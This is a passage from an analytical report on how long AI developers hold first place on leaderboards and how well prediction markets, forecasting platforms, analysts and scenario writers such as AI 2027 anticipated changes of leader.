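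Another option is to look at earlier technology races. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulated the years in which different states first acquired technologies such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight. He wanted to know how long a leading project usually has before its nearest rival acquires the same technology, since a project with a long enough lead might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in that time. The dates of the first tests and launches give the gaps in months.

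| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

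The length of a lead can depend on how the milestone is defined, even when the milestone is an explosion. The fusion bomb has two gaps because the Soviet test of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the first Soviet bomb of the modern two-stage design came in 1955.

This table can't show how often the leader changed, because the first state to test a fission bomb will always be the first. The gap is how long a second state took to do the same thing, which is closer to the forward-looking gap between AI models. The comparable figure for AI is how long a different developer took to beat each record-setting model on the ECI, and the median was about three months for the 18 models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. AI developers have caught up about as fast as the two superpowers did in space, and much faster than the Soviet Union did with the fission bomb.

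The comparison is mainly a reason not to assume that a lead will always last three months. All four races had the same two main contestants, yet the longest gap was about 65 times the shortest. If some future AI capability is more like the fission bomb, hard to reproduce and developed in secret, a lead could last years, even though no lead since 2023 has.

The old races mislead in other ways. Their milestones were clear yes-or-no events, whereas the AI frontier keeps moving, so a rival that matches last spring's model may still be behind. The contestants were governments with wartime or Cold War budgets, and Soviet bomb designers worked partly from American secrets that spies had passed to them. Bostrom chose strategically important technologies, which rival states try hardest to match, so the gaps may be shorter than for inventions in general. Being first at one milestone was also a poor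 guide to who would be first at later ones. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States landed the first people on the Moon.

The record since 2023 is the better comparison class for a question about next summer, because it involves the same companies and the same kind of competition. Neither class is good for a question about 2030, so a sensible forecaster would start from the recent rate, widen the range a great deal, and keep some probability for a long lead like the one seen with the fission bomb.

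### Rerunning the count

Anyone can update these figures in a spreadsheet, and the steps are short.

1. Fix the measure, the unit (model or developer), the smallest lead that counts and a rule for ties in advance. The tie rule can matter. If two companies are still level after the ranks and scores, Polymarket's rules for December 2026 decide by alphabetical order, while Kalshi's look at the number of votes and then at which model came out first.
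2. Write down who was first on the last day of each month. Check Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) or the equivalent for changes of method, since a new scoring rule can change the leader without a new model.
3. Count the steps (month-ends minus one) and the changes, and divide the changes by the steps to get r.
4. Calculate the 95% range. With x changes in n steps, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.025, x, n−x+1) gives the low end and BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n−x) the high end. If x is zero, the low end is zero.
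5. For an unbroken lead of m months, calculate (1 − r)^m with r and again with both ends of the range.
6. For first place on a given date, use the formula with k developers, then go back through the record and count how often the leader really was first again after the same interval. If the two disagree, trust the count more, unless it rests on only a few cases.
7. Repeat the whole thing with a second measure and report both answers.

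For example, if Google was still first on Arena on 30 November 2026, as its position six days earlier suggests, the record has two changes in 15 steps. The rate then falls from 14% to 13%, its range becomes 2% to 40%, and the chance of a year without a change of leader rises from 16% to 18%.

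## How forecasting platforms and prediction markets did

Forecasting with the constant monthly rate requires no knowledge of AI, so people who follow release dates and try new models ought to do better. They have made many forecasts on these platforms and markets. Most concern first place on Arena's text ranking, so they test whether anyone foresaw Google's and Anthropic's leads there, but not OpenAI's long leads on the ECI.

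### Two forecasts, scored

Forecasters use the Brier score because a forecast of 52% can't simply be right or wrong. Each possible answer counts as 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gave 100% to a wrong answer scores 2.

In December 2025 the crowd on Good Judgment Open forecast which organisation would be first on Arena on 22 May 2026. Anthropic was.

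| Answer | Forecast | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 52.00% | 0 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI | 19.71% | 0 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 12.79% | 1 | 0.761 |
| xAI | 6.93% | 0 | 0.005 |
| A Chinese organisation | 5.71% | 0 | 0.003 |
| Another organisation | 2.86% | 0 | 0.001 |

The crowd's Brier score, summed over the six answers, was 1.08, which is worse than the 0.83 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability. (The Brier scores in this section were calculated for this report from the forecasts.)

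One bad score doesn't prove much, because events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight. The trend is stronger evidence. The crowd had lowered Anthropic's probability by eight points over the previous month, and Anthropic took the lead about two months later.

In January 2026 the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave Google a 41% chance of leading Arena on 13 November 2026, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, a Chinese organisation 10% and anyone else 2%. Google did lead on that date, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.44. OpenAI's probability had risen the most over the previous month, by 11 points, but OpenAI did not lead Arena at any month-end from August 2025 to October 2026.

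Neither result is in real doubt. DataLearner's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜* (2026) reproduces Arena's ranking of 28 May, six days after the first target date. Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 1,502 points, and it had also been first at the end of April. Google led the weekly ranking that covered 13 November.

Google was also first when the crowd made each forecast, so the no-change forecast puts 100% on Google both times. It scores 2 for May and 0 for November, an average of 1.00 against the crowd's 0.76. The crowd added information by this test, though the no-change forecast loses mostly because it is so certain, and even equal odds beat it with a score of 0.83.

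A fairer comparison is with the formula from the previous section, using its 14% monthly rate and three developers. It gives Google about a 51% chance for May and 39% for November, almost exactly the crowd's forecasts. If the remaining probability is split equally between the other two developers, the formula scores 0.89 and 0.55, an average of 0.72. The crowd did no better than the formula, though the formula has an unfair advantage because its rate comes from a record that includes those months.

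### The other questions on the platforms

The scores look far better for two Good Judgment Open questions that closed in 2025. The crowd gave Google an 84% chance on the day the site settled its question about 30 September, which scores 0.04. It finished at 93% on the question about 14 November, which scores 0.01.

But those are closing forecasts, and by closing day anyone could see the answer on Arena's website. Good Judgment Open also compares each forecaster's daily scores with the median forecaster's. The best of the 128 people who forecast on the September question beat the median by 0.46. The best possible score is zero, so the median forecaster must have averaged at least 0.46 over the life of the question. The same reasoning gives at least 0.52 for the November question, which had 67 forecasters.

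The September figure is the more embarrassing of the two, because Google was first both when the question opened in June, with 1,446 points against 1,435 for OpenAI's o3, and when it closed. A forecaster who gave Google a 100% chance in June and never updated would have scored 0, the best possible score.

The November forecast would also have scored very badly, at about 1.87, if the question had been about 17 November, three days from its actual date. xAI was in first place on that day only, and the crowd's closing probabilities gave it 0%.

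The question about 29 May 2026 opened on 11 February, six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first day, the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave Anthropic 34%, Google 29.5% and xAI 22%. Anthropic won, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.58, better than the 0.80 for equal odds on five answers. This is the only one of these snapshots in which the crowd correctly favored a company other than the established leader. But forecasters could already try the model that went on to win, and there can't have been many forecasters on the first day.

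The research organisation RAND runs a similar platform. The question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by...* (2024) was whether a Chinese developer's model would reach Arena's top three within a year of October 2024. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 23 January 2025. The 88 forecasters finished at 30% for yes, which scores 0.98, worse than the 0.50 a coin toss would have scored. Most of them didn't react to R1's release, which came three days before the question closed.

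Traders then overcorrected. After R1 came out, the odds of a Chinese model reaching first place rose above 40%, Kubinec reported in *Prediction markets* for the newsletter The Deep View. By December 2025 they were about 2%. No Chinese developer has yet led Arena at a month-end.

Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have*... used a different measure, the highest MMLU score among publicly available models. Its 41 forecasters gave OpenAI 49.9%, Anthropic 29% and Google DeepMind 16.7%. OpenAI probably had the top score, since its o1 also led the ECI that day, and in that case the forecast scores 0.36. OpenAI and Google were tied on Arena at the time.

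Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), a play-money market on the leader at the end of 2025, records that tie. In August 2025 its users gave Google a 45% chance, OpenAI 24% and xAI 14%. Google won, and the forecast scores about 0.39. Manifold would have named joint winners if two organisations had tied at the deadline, unlike the real-money exchanges.

### What the contracts pay out on

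Prediction markets need stricter rules because traders dispute payouts. Polymarket and Kalshi both use only Arena's text ranking without style control to settle their markets on which AI model is best. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

DeFi Rate lists the remaining differences. Kalshi checks at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon, so a model that takes the lead at 11 a.m. wins on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Polymarket ignores models that Arena marks "AutoEval". If Arena is offline at noon, Polymarket uses the first ranking to appear afterwards.

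Polymarket's August 2025 rules, which Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces, broke ties in score by alphabetical order, so Google would have beaten OpenAI or xAI. Kalshi would have paid nobody in a tie, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). A trader who backed Google on both exchanges could therefore have won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi, even though both used the same table at nearly the same time. Polymarket now compares unrounded scores before using alphabetical order, so the alphabetical rule will almost never apply.

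Each of Kalshi's monthly contracts names a single model, and the winner may not be on the list. In July, September and October 2026, three of the last four months on record, every listed model lost. Traders had put $1.7 million into the July contracts. Kalshi draws up the list in advance, so it goes out of date sooner as releases come faster. The prices of the listed models should add up to less than 100%, because an unlisted model might win.

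For the same reason, a trader can't add up the prices of the contracts on Claude models to get Anthropic's chance of winning. Kalshi's year-end contracts are more like Polymarket's because they cover whole product families, such as Gemini or Claude.

### The GPT-5 launch

In August 2025, the markets' detailed rules determined who made money. Early that month, Polymarket traders gave a 75% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by Sunday 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. OpenAI released it on Thursday 7 August.

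By most measures OpenAI was now ahead. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that the strongest version of GPT-5 ranked first in every category on LMArena and first on the Artificial Analysis composite. It also ranked first on the ECI among the 136 models Epoch tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Any of these results would have given a trader good reason to buy OpenAI's contract for the end of August.

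But the contract used Arena's scores with style control off, and on those Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead of GPT-5. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter misread Google's high price as a sign that traders expected Gemini 3 within weeks. Another replied that the ranking used in the contract had Gemini 2.5 above GPT-5.

Raab (2025) reports in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* that Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, saw that people were misreading a ranking site, put $4,500 on Gemini and made $10,000 within hours by selling once other traders reached the same view. A contract pays at most a dollar, so if the whole profit came from that stake, McCoy must have bought at 31 cents or less.

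Other traders' records are consistent with this. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists average purchase prices for some of the most successful traders in the OpenAI contract. One paid 26.8 cents for "No", which implies that OpenAI's chance was then about 73%. Another paid 97.8 cents, which implies about 2%. Some bought "Yes" at prices from 16 to 52 cents. The list has no dates, so it can't show how many hours the fall took, but OpenAI clearly went from favourite to having almost no chance in the market, although the answer to the question hardly changed.

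The race was still close. PYMNTS quotes a Kalshi user who noticed a tie on Arena earlier in the month, and Gemini was only slightly ahead on 28 August, three days before Google won.

In Raab's account, which is sometimes treated as a story about clever markets, the price ended up in the right place because a few people read the rules. None of them needed to judge whether GPT-5 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a policymaker who took OpenAI's collapsing price as news about its technology would have been misled.

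### Prices before the lead changed

Polymarket also had a year-long contract on which company would be first at the end of 2025. In the first week of January, when Google and OpenAI were tied on Arena, its odds were 36% for Google, 33% for OpenAI, 12% for xAI and 10% for Anthropic, according to the text of Manifold's question. Google won. The forecast scores about 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.50 for a no-change forecast that split its probability between the two tied companies.

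Kalshi's traders took longer to settle on Google. ChatGPT was the favourite when the contract opened in November 2024. Kubinec reports that after xAI released Grok 3, Grok was the favourite for two weeks in March 2025, at 35%. By 19 August Gemini had reached 59%, up from nearly 50% earlier that week, according to blocmates' *59% of Kalshi Traders Bet Gemini Will Outshine ChatGPT and Grok* (2025).

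(The headline misreads the number. A price of 59 cents means that the last buyer and seller agreed on 59 cents. It doesn't mean that 59% of traders backed Gemini, and a handful of large bets can produce it.)

On 28 August, Gemini was at 58% on Kalshi and Google was at 66% on Polymarket. Those forecasts score about 0.24 and 0.16, both better than Manifold's. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, Gemini's price on Kalshi rose above 91%.

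All of these late prices favoured the company that already led. The next table therefore shows how much probability forecasters gave to whoever was first at the time, alongside the figure from the formula with a 14% monthly rate and three developers, calculated for this report. The June price comes from a price list in Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 9?*, and the March 2026 prices come from PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026).

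| Forecast | Target date | Leader at the time | Probability for that leader | Formula | Leader first on the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, 28 August 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Google | 58% | 58% | yes |
| Polymarket, 28 August 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Google | 66% | 58% | yes |
| Polymarket, December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Google | 74% | 66% | no |
| Good Judgment Open, December 2025 | 22 May 2026 | Google | 52% | 51% | no |
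| Polymarket, December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Google | 65% | 49% | no |
| Good Judgment Open, January 2026 | 13 November 2026 | Google | 41% | 39% | yes, after losing the lead |
| Polymarket, 24 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Anthropic | 97% | 96% | yes |
| Polymarket, 24 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | 57% | 64% | yes |
| Kalshi, 24 March 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic | 48% | 40% | not settled |
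| Polymarket, about 10 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | 91% | 90% | yes |

Forecasters with money or reputation at stake, who knew which models were coming, gave the leader a probability surprisingly close to that of a formula based only on how many months are left. The differences are eight points or less in every row except Polymarket's 65% for June 2026, which was 16 points too high for Google.

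The forecasters got the general risk of losing the lead about right, without the later record that the formula uses. The 97% a week before the deadline and the 48% nine months before it were both sensible. But the near-certain forecasts were sensible because leaders seldom lose first place within a week, so someone who just names the current leader on the 24th of each month will look like a very good forecaster.

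Forecasters foresaw a change of leader only if the probability they gave the next leader rose before the takeover.

That didn't happen before February 2026. In December, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March, which left at most 26% for everyone else, so that forecast scores at least 1.10. The June forecast scores at least 0.85. Good Judgment Open's crowd put Anthropic third, behind Google and OpenAI. These three failures aren't independent, because Claude Opus 4.6 caused them all. All three sets of forecasters gave Google a clear or narrow majority, and there is no sign in any of them that anyone expected Anthropic to take the lead.

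Forecasts did a little better on October 2026, when Google took first place back. Kalshi's prices for the end of the year, taken in March, had Google as the main challenger at 26%, ahead of OpenAI at 14% and xAI at 11%, so its traders picked the right challenger about six months early. On the same day, Polymarket's traders had OpenAI as the main challenger for June at 28%, with Google just behind at 26.5%. PredictMarketCap attributes the 28% to the expected release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which traders gave an 89% chance of arriving by the end of June. OpenAI released it in April, but Anthropic stayed first on Arena.

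Traders correctly predicted the release but misjudged its effect on the Arena ranking. GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on the ECI, though. Perhaps some of the forecasters who kept favouring OpenAI were thinking of the general frontier, while Arena's votes measured something else.

The June prices also need to be scaled down, because the four companies' prices add up to 116% and the probabilities for a single winner can't exceed 100%. Scaling them to total 100% lowers Anthropic's price from 57% to 49%, further below the formula, and the forecast then scores 0.37. A market price copied into a plan without this check can overstate the probability. DeFi Rate also notes that the last price paid may be very different from what sellers are asking now.

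### Thin trading and inside information

Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best AI company had about $202 million in reported trading volume between August 2025 and October 2026, and Kalshi's on named models had about $12 million. Both totals are sums of DeFi Rate's figures, and the two exchanges count volume differently. Volume varied widely by month; for example, Polymarket's December 2025 contract drew $36.3 million and its August 2026 contract $3.3 million.

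Kalshi's contract for June 2026 drew less than $56,000 in total. McCoy's stake on Gemini would have been 8% of that. In a market this small, one confident trader can move the price a long way, and it will stay there unless another trader thinks it is worth correcting.

Traders often don't find it worthwhile to push a near-certain leader's price to 100%. PredictMarketCap gives the example of a leader priced at 97%. Pushing the price to 99.9% means risking $99.90 to win ten cents and locking up the money until the end of the month. Prices therefore stop short of 100% even when nobody doubts the outcome, and part of the three-point gap at 97% compensates traders for tying up their money.

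Among Kalshi and Polymarket contracts lasting 90 days or more, those with more trading had more accurate prices, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026). The analysis covered contracts from January 2024 to March 2026 and compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with what happened. It found no significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy among shorter contracts, possibly because the busiest ones attract badly informed traders or consist of a few people betting large sums. Most bets on next month's best AI model are on these shorter contracts, so high volume is no reason to trust their prices.

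The article argues that AI contracts in particular offer little to anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation, because some cover only a week and all of them rely on Arena, which it says AI experts don't regard as a credible measure. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a competitor's interest in the conclusion. He is clearly right about the one-week contracts, but his complaint about Arena is weaker if a company wants to know which answers people prefer.

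Trading on inside information could make prediction markets more accurate but less fair. An employee of OpenAI or Google may know a release date or test score weeks before anyone else. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a total of over $13,000, according to The Information, a technology news site. Digital Money Box had reported similar talk in August about large purchases by new accounts just before GPT-5 came out. By December, more companies were extending their insider trading rules to prediction markets.

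Kubinec doubts that anything improper happened, since few people would risk a job at one of the world's most valuable private companies for a few thousand dollars. That is a fair point about senior staff with shares, but it applies less to contractors or to friends who heard something from an employee. Nobody has published proof either way.

Little inside knowledge about the next leader seems to have reached prediction market prices. Somebody at Anthropic presumably knew in December 2025 that a stronger model was close, yet Polymarket still gave Google a 74% chance of leading in March. Either those people didn't trade, or they didn't know how much Arena's voters would like the model. Employees can know when their company will release a model, but its ranking also depends on what rivals release that month and on thousands of outside votes.

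### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of how capable AI will be have a worse record, and they have consistently been too low. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

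The sample includes Todd's own forecasts. In August 2025, on a forecasting panel called LEAP, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters also expected METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to be three hours at the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April.

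The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

Todd gives two reasons for the early errors. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a steady trend it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

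Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on coding and computer use. Their only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. Todd, who was more bullish than most of a different panel, forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for a year later.

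Errors like Todd's are easier to learn from than errors about which company will lead. If forecasters always underestimate progress, they can raise their next forecast, and Todd says the later ones were more accurate. That correction doesn't help them predict the leader, because underestimating all the companies at once leaves their order unchanged. A forecaster could have known in August 2025 that FrontierMath would be nearly solved within 13 months and still not have known whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would be on top of Arena that week.

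Forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress will probably overestimate how long the current leader will stay ahead, because faster progress shortens stays at the top.

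## What company leaders, analysts, scenario writers and investors expected

Chief executives, analysts and essayists reach far more people than traders and platform users do, but unlike them seldom commit to a number or a closing date. That makes their statements harder to score, so a statement counts as a forecast here only if it has a date, makes a claim that could prove false, and has an outcome to compare with the claim.

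Much of what people wrote after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 was not a forecast that could be checked. Brown, in *Maybe Google Does Win It All*, a newsletter for The Information, wondered about giving up ChatGPT for Gemini, but the "maybe" in the title means no outcome could refute it. Praas, Ríos and Balland (2025), in *Google is back on top*, reported that Gemini had passed OpenAI's whole GPT family on the Intelligence Index for the first time, a description of that day's ranking. Ten days later Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, called Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus the two best models in the world. None of these writers made a claim about the following year, though readers may have taken their statements as forecasts.

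The forecasts that qualify come from very different people. The earliest is a leaked memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the memo, has also made bold forecasts about Google, one in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) and two in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). (GCP is Google's cloud computing business.) DailyAI reported a much-quoted remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in New Delhi in June 2023.

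In *Review of past predictions*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus graded a set of forecasts for 2024, added new ones for 2025 and quoted one by Elon Musk. In *Scoring 2025's Predictions*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) graded ten forecasts. Three more entries come from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, and reposted by Manuel on the Effective Altruism Forum.

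| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google researcher (leaked memo) | Open-source AI will outcompete Google and OpenAI | The best open-weight models were still about six months behind in spring 2026 | Wrong so far |
| June 2023 | Sam Altman | Indian start-ups can't hope to compete with OpenAI on foundation models | No Indian model has come near the frontier, but a Chinese start-up's did in January 2025 | Partly right |
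| August 2023 | Patel and Nishball | Google will use 5 times GPT-4's training compute by the end of 2023, with a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024 | Probably neither | Probably wrong |
| March 2024 | Marcus | 2024 will bring 7 to 10 models of GPT-4's level, no massive advance and very little moat | Over 20 such models, the first reasoning models, three more changes of leader on the ECI | Partly right |
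| April 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | It wasn't | Wrong |
| For 2025 | Tunguz | Google will continue its surge in AI | First on Arena at every month-end from August, first on the ECI for 45 days | Too vague |
| New Year 2025 | Marcus | American and Chinese models will converge, and some European ones will catch up | Google and OpenAI converged, but China was at least eight ECI points behind at the end of the year | Partly right |
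| April 2025 | AI 2027 | In late 2025 the leader's rivals will be 3 to 9 months behind | Google was less than two months behind | Wrong |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | China's best developer will be about six months behind in mid-2026 | Four to six months | Right |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | China will start to merge its AI developers' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong |
| July 2026 | Kan and colleagues | Meta and xAI will probably both pass Google by the end of 2026 | Both were behind Google in late November | Wrong so far |
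| August 2026 | Kan and colleagues | Google has no chance of leading again | Google led Arena and the Intelligence Index in October | Wrong |

Only one of the twelve forecasts clearly succeeded, but that isn't an accuracy rate for forecasts in general. People tend to remember and quote bold forecasts, which fail more often than cautious ones. A 2023 forecast that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably all still be near the top in 2026 would have been less likely to be quoted.

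### Forecasts from people with a stake

The Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, an advantage that rivals can't easily overcome. Volunteers had obtained the leaked parameters of Meta's LLaMA model and were improving it within weeks at very little cost. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting writing about language models in some time. SemiAnalysis published it with a note that it and other researchers it had asked disagreed. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, later said that the memo was probably genuine but that its conclusions were wrong.

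The memo was half right about the moat. Anthropic passed OpenAI on the ECI less than ten months later, but Anthropic was also a well-funded company that kept its parameters private, and open-weight developers stayed months behind both. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite mistake by forecasting that open models would fade. His forecast is the clearest miss among the eight predictions in *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026). Since 2023 open-weight models have neither taken the lead nor faded, and a forecast that they would remain a few months behind would have been more accurate than either.

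In New Delhi, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google in India, asked Altman whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Altman called competing with OpenAI "totally hopeless", then added that it was the start-ups' job to try anyway. Taken narrowly, the remark has held up. Taken as a claim about any smaller company, which is how many people heard it, it did badly. DeepSeek's R1 came within three points of OpenAI's best model on the ECI in January 2025. (DeepSeek had a hedge fund's money behind it, so it isn't an example of a few engineers with a tiny budget.)

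Altman was back in India on 5 February 2025, 16 days after R1 came out. According to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*, Altman said the 2023 remark had been about cost and that people had perhaps taken it out of context. Altman still considered it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. That may well be what Altman meant in 2023. But OpenAI benefits if potential rivals and their backers give up, so its chief executive's opinion that they should is weak evidence that they will fail. However, people with a stake are often well informed, and Altman knew far better than most what training a frontier model cost.

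Musk's forecast raises the same problem, since he had started xAI the year before. The forecast was about capability, so it would not have helped rank developers even if it had come true. It was also far too early. In Hong's tests in November 2026, nearly a year after Musk's date, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

### SemiAnalysis on Google

Like company leaders, analysts have something to sell, and a confident forecast sells better than a hedged one. SemiAnalysis has written about Google's prospects at three very different moments, so readers can see how its view changed.

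In August 2023 Patel and Nishball wrote that Google, a sleeping giant, had woken up and would use five times as much computing power as OpenAI had used for GPT-4's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) summarised their argument as a claim that Google would win AI because it had the most top-flight chips, and described Altman's response as defensive. The title of Patel and Nishball's article invited that reading, but their forecast covered only computing power. They left open whether Google would dare to release such models without weakening them.

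Google never published the training compute for its first Gemini models. Epoch lists the largest of them, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, among the models of roughly GPT-4's scale, so the forecast of five times GPT-4 was probably too high. The longer forecast, 20 times GPT-4 by the end of 2024, looks worse. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had carried out a training run much bigger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which outsiders usually put at about ten times GPT-4. The project stresses that its estimate is very uncertain, but reaching 20 times by the end of 2024 would have required a large secret run.

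Even a correct forecast of computing power would have been a poor guide to the ranking. Google ranked first on Arena in November 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Google Gemini unexpectedly surges to No. 1 over OpenAI*, and first led the ECI in March 2025, 19 months after the article. Patel and Nishball's list of the organisations with the most computing power per researcher has proved much more accurate. It named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta. If X stands for Musk's xAI, five of the six have since either led the ECI or come within about a point of the leader. Only Inflection, a start-up, dropped out. The list includes no Chinese companies, but it was a good list of contenders. Predicting which companies can compete seems to be much easier than predicting which of them will lead.

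Patel, Xie and Nishball thought Google had one of the two best models in the world by November 2025. Nine months later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote that Google's "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero."

They had plenty of evidence. Two days earlier, Google had announced an overhaul of DeepMind's leadership. Hassabis was no longer running it day to day, and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most respected engineers, was leaving with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. Google had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro without an announcement, and its stopgap model was worse than the leading Chinese open-weight ones. Kan and colleagues put Gemini in eighth or ninth place. More than a fifth of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) due to ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic.

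Google's Gemini 4 Argon took first place on Arena about eight weeks after the article, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index after 82 days. SemiAnalysis has since admitted the error.

The evidence did not account for timing. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Alphabet had confirmed in July that it had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. Departures in August can't do much harm to a model that is already in training. They should affect later models, so they may still matter. Kan and colleagues considered the best case for Google, that a new team could start afresh, but rejected it because they blamed Google's slow and timid culture. That argument also concerns the long run, but they used it to rule out Google's next release.

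In mid-2026, FutureSearch also noted that Google was about 15 points behind on the Intelligence Index and outside the top 15. But it considered a low rank between generations a poor reason to rule Google out, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both ranked first on that index at launch.

The base rate also gives Google a chance above zero. Arena's month-end record up to July 2026 has one change of leader in 11 steps, and with three developers the earlier formula gives Google a 12% chance of leading at the end of October (calculated here). Someone who held that forecast would still have thought Google unlikely to lead, but would have kept it in their plans, which a forecast of zero gives no reason to do.

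Each time SemiAnalysis judged Google, its opinion reflected Google's latest release. This is probably the most common error in the collection, and people with no stake make it too. Praas and colleagues wrote on 18 November 2025 that the story of Google crawling behind its rivals "ends today". OpenAI was back in first place on the ECI 23 days later. If a writer would have ranked the companies very differently just before the latest launch, that writer's judgement is mostly about one model.

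### AI 2027 as a forecast of the lead

AI 2027 is the most detailed forecast of how large a lead would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through, so they wrote theirs as a story with many dates and numbers.

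In the scenario AI 2027, the leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind in late 2025. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, and faster than its competitors' do. Other companies match its public models, but in late 2026, just as they seem to be catching up, it releases a much better one. In January 2027 it keeps its newest model, Agent-2, from the public because of the dangers.

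In the scenario "AI 2027", the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government then starts to pool the research of the country's AI companies, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model.

When the authors graded the 2025 part in February 2026, they judged the race closer than they had predicted, with the top American companies zero to two months apart. This fits the ECI, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was 2.0 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro at the end of 2025. That gap equals about 52 days of progress at the usual trend (calculated here).

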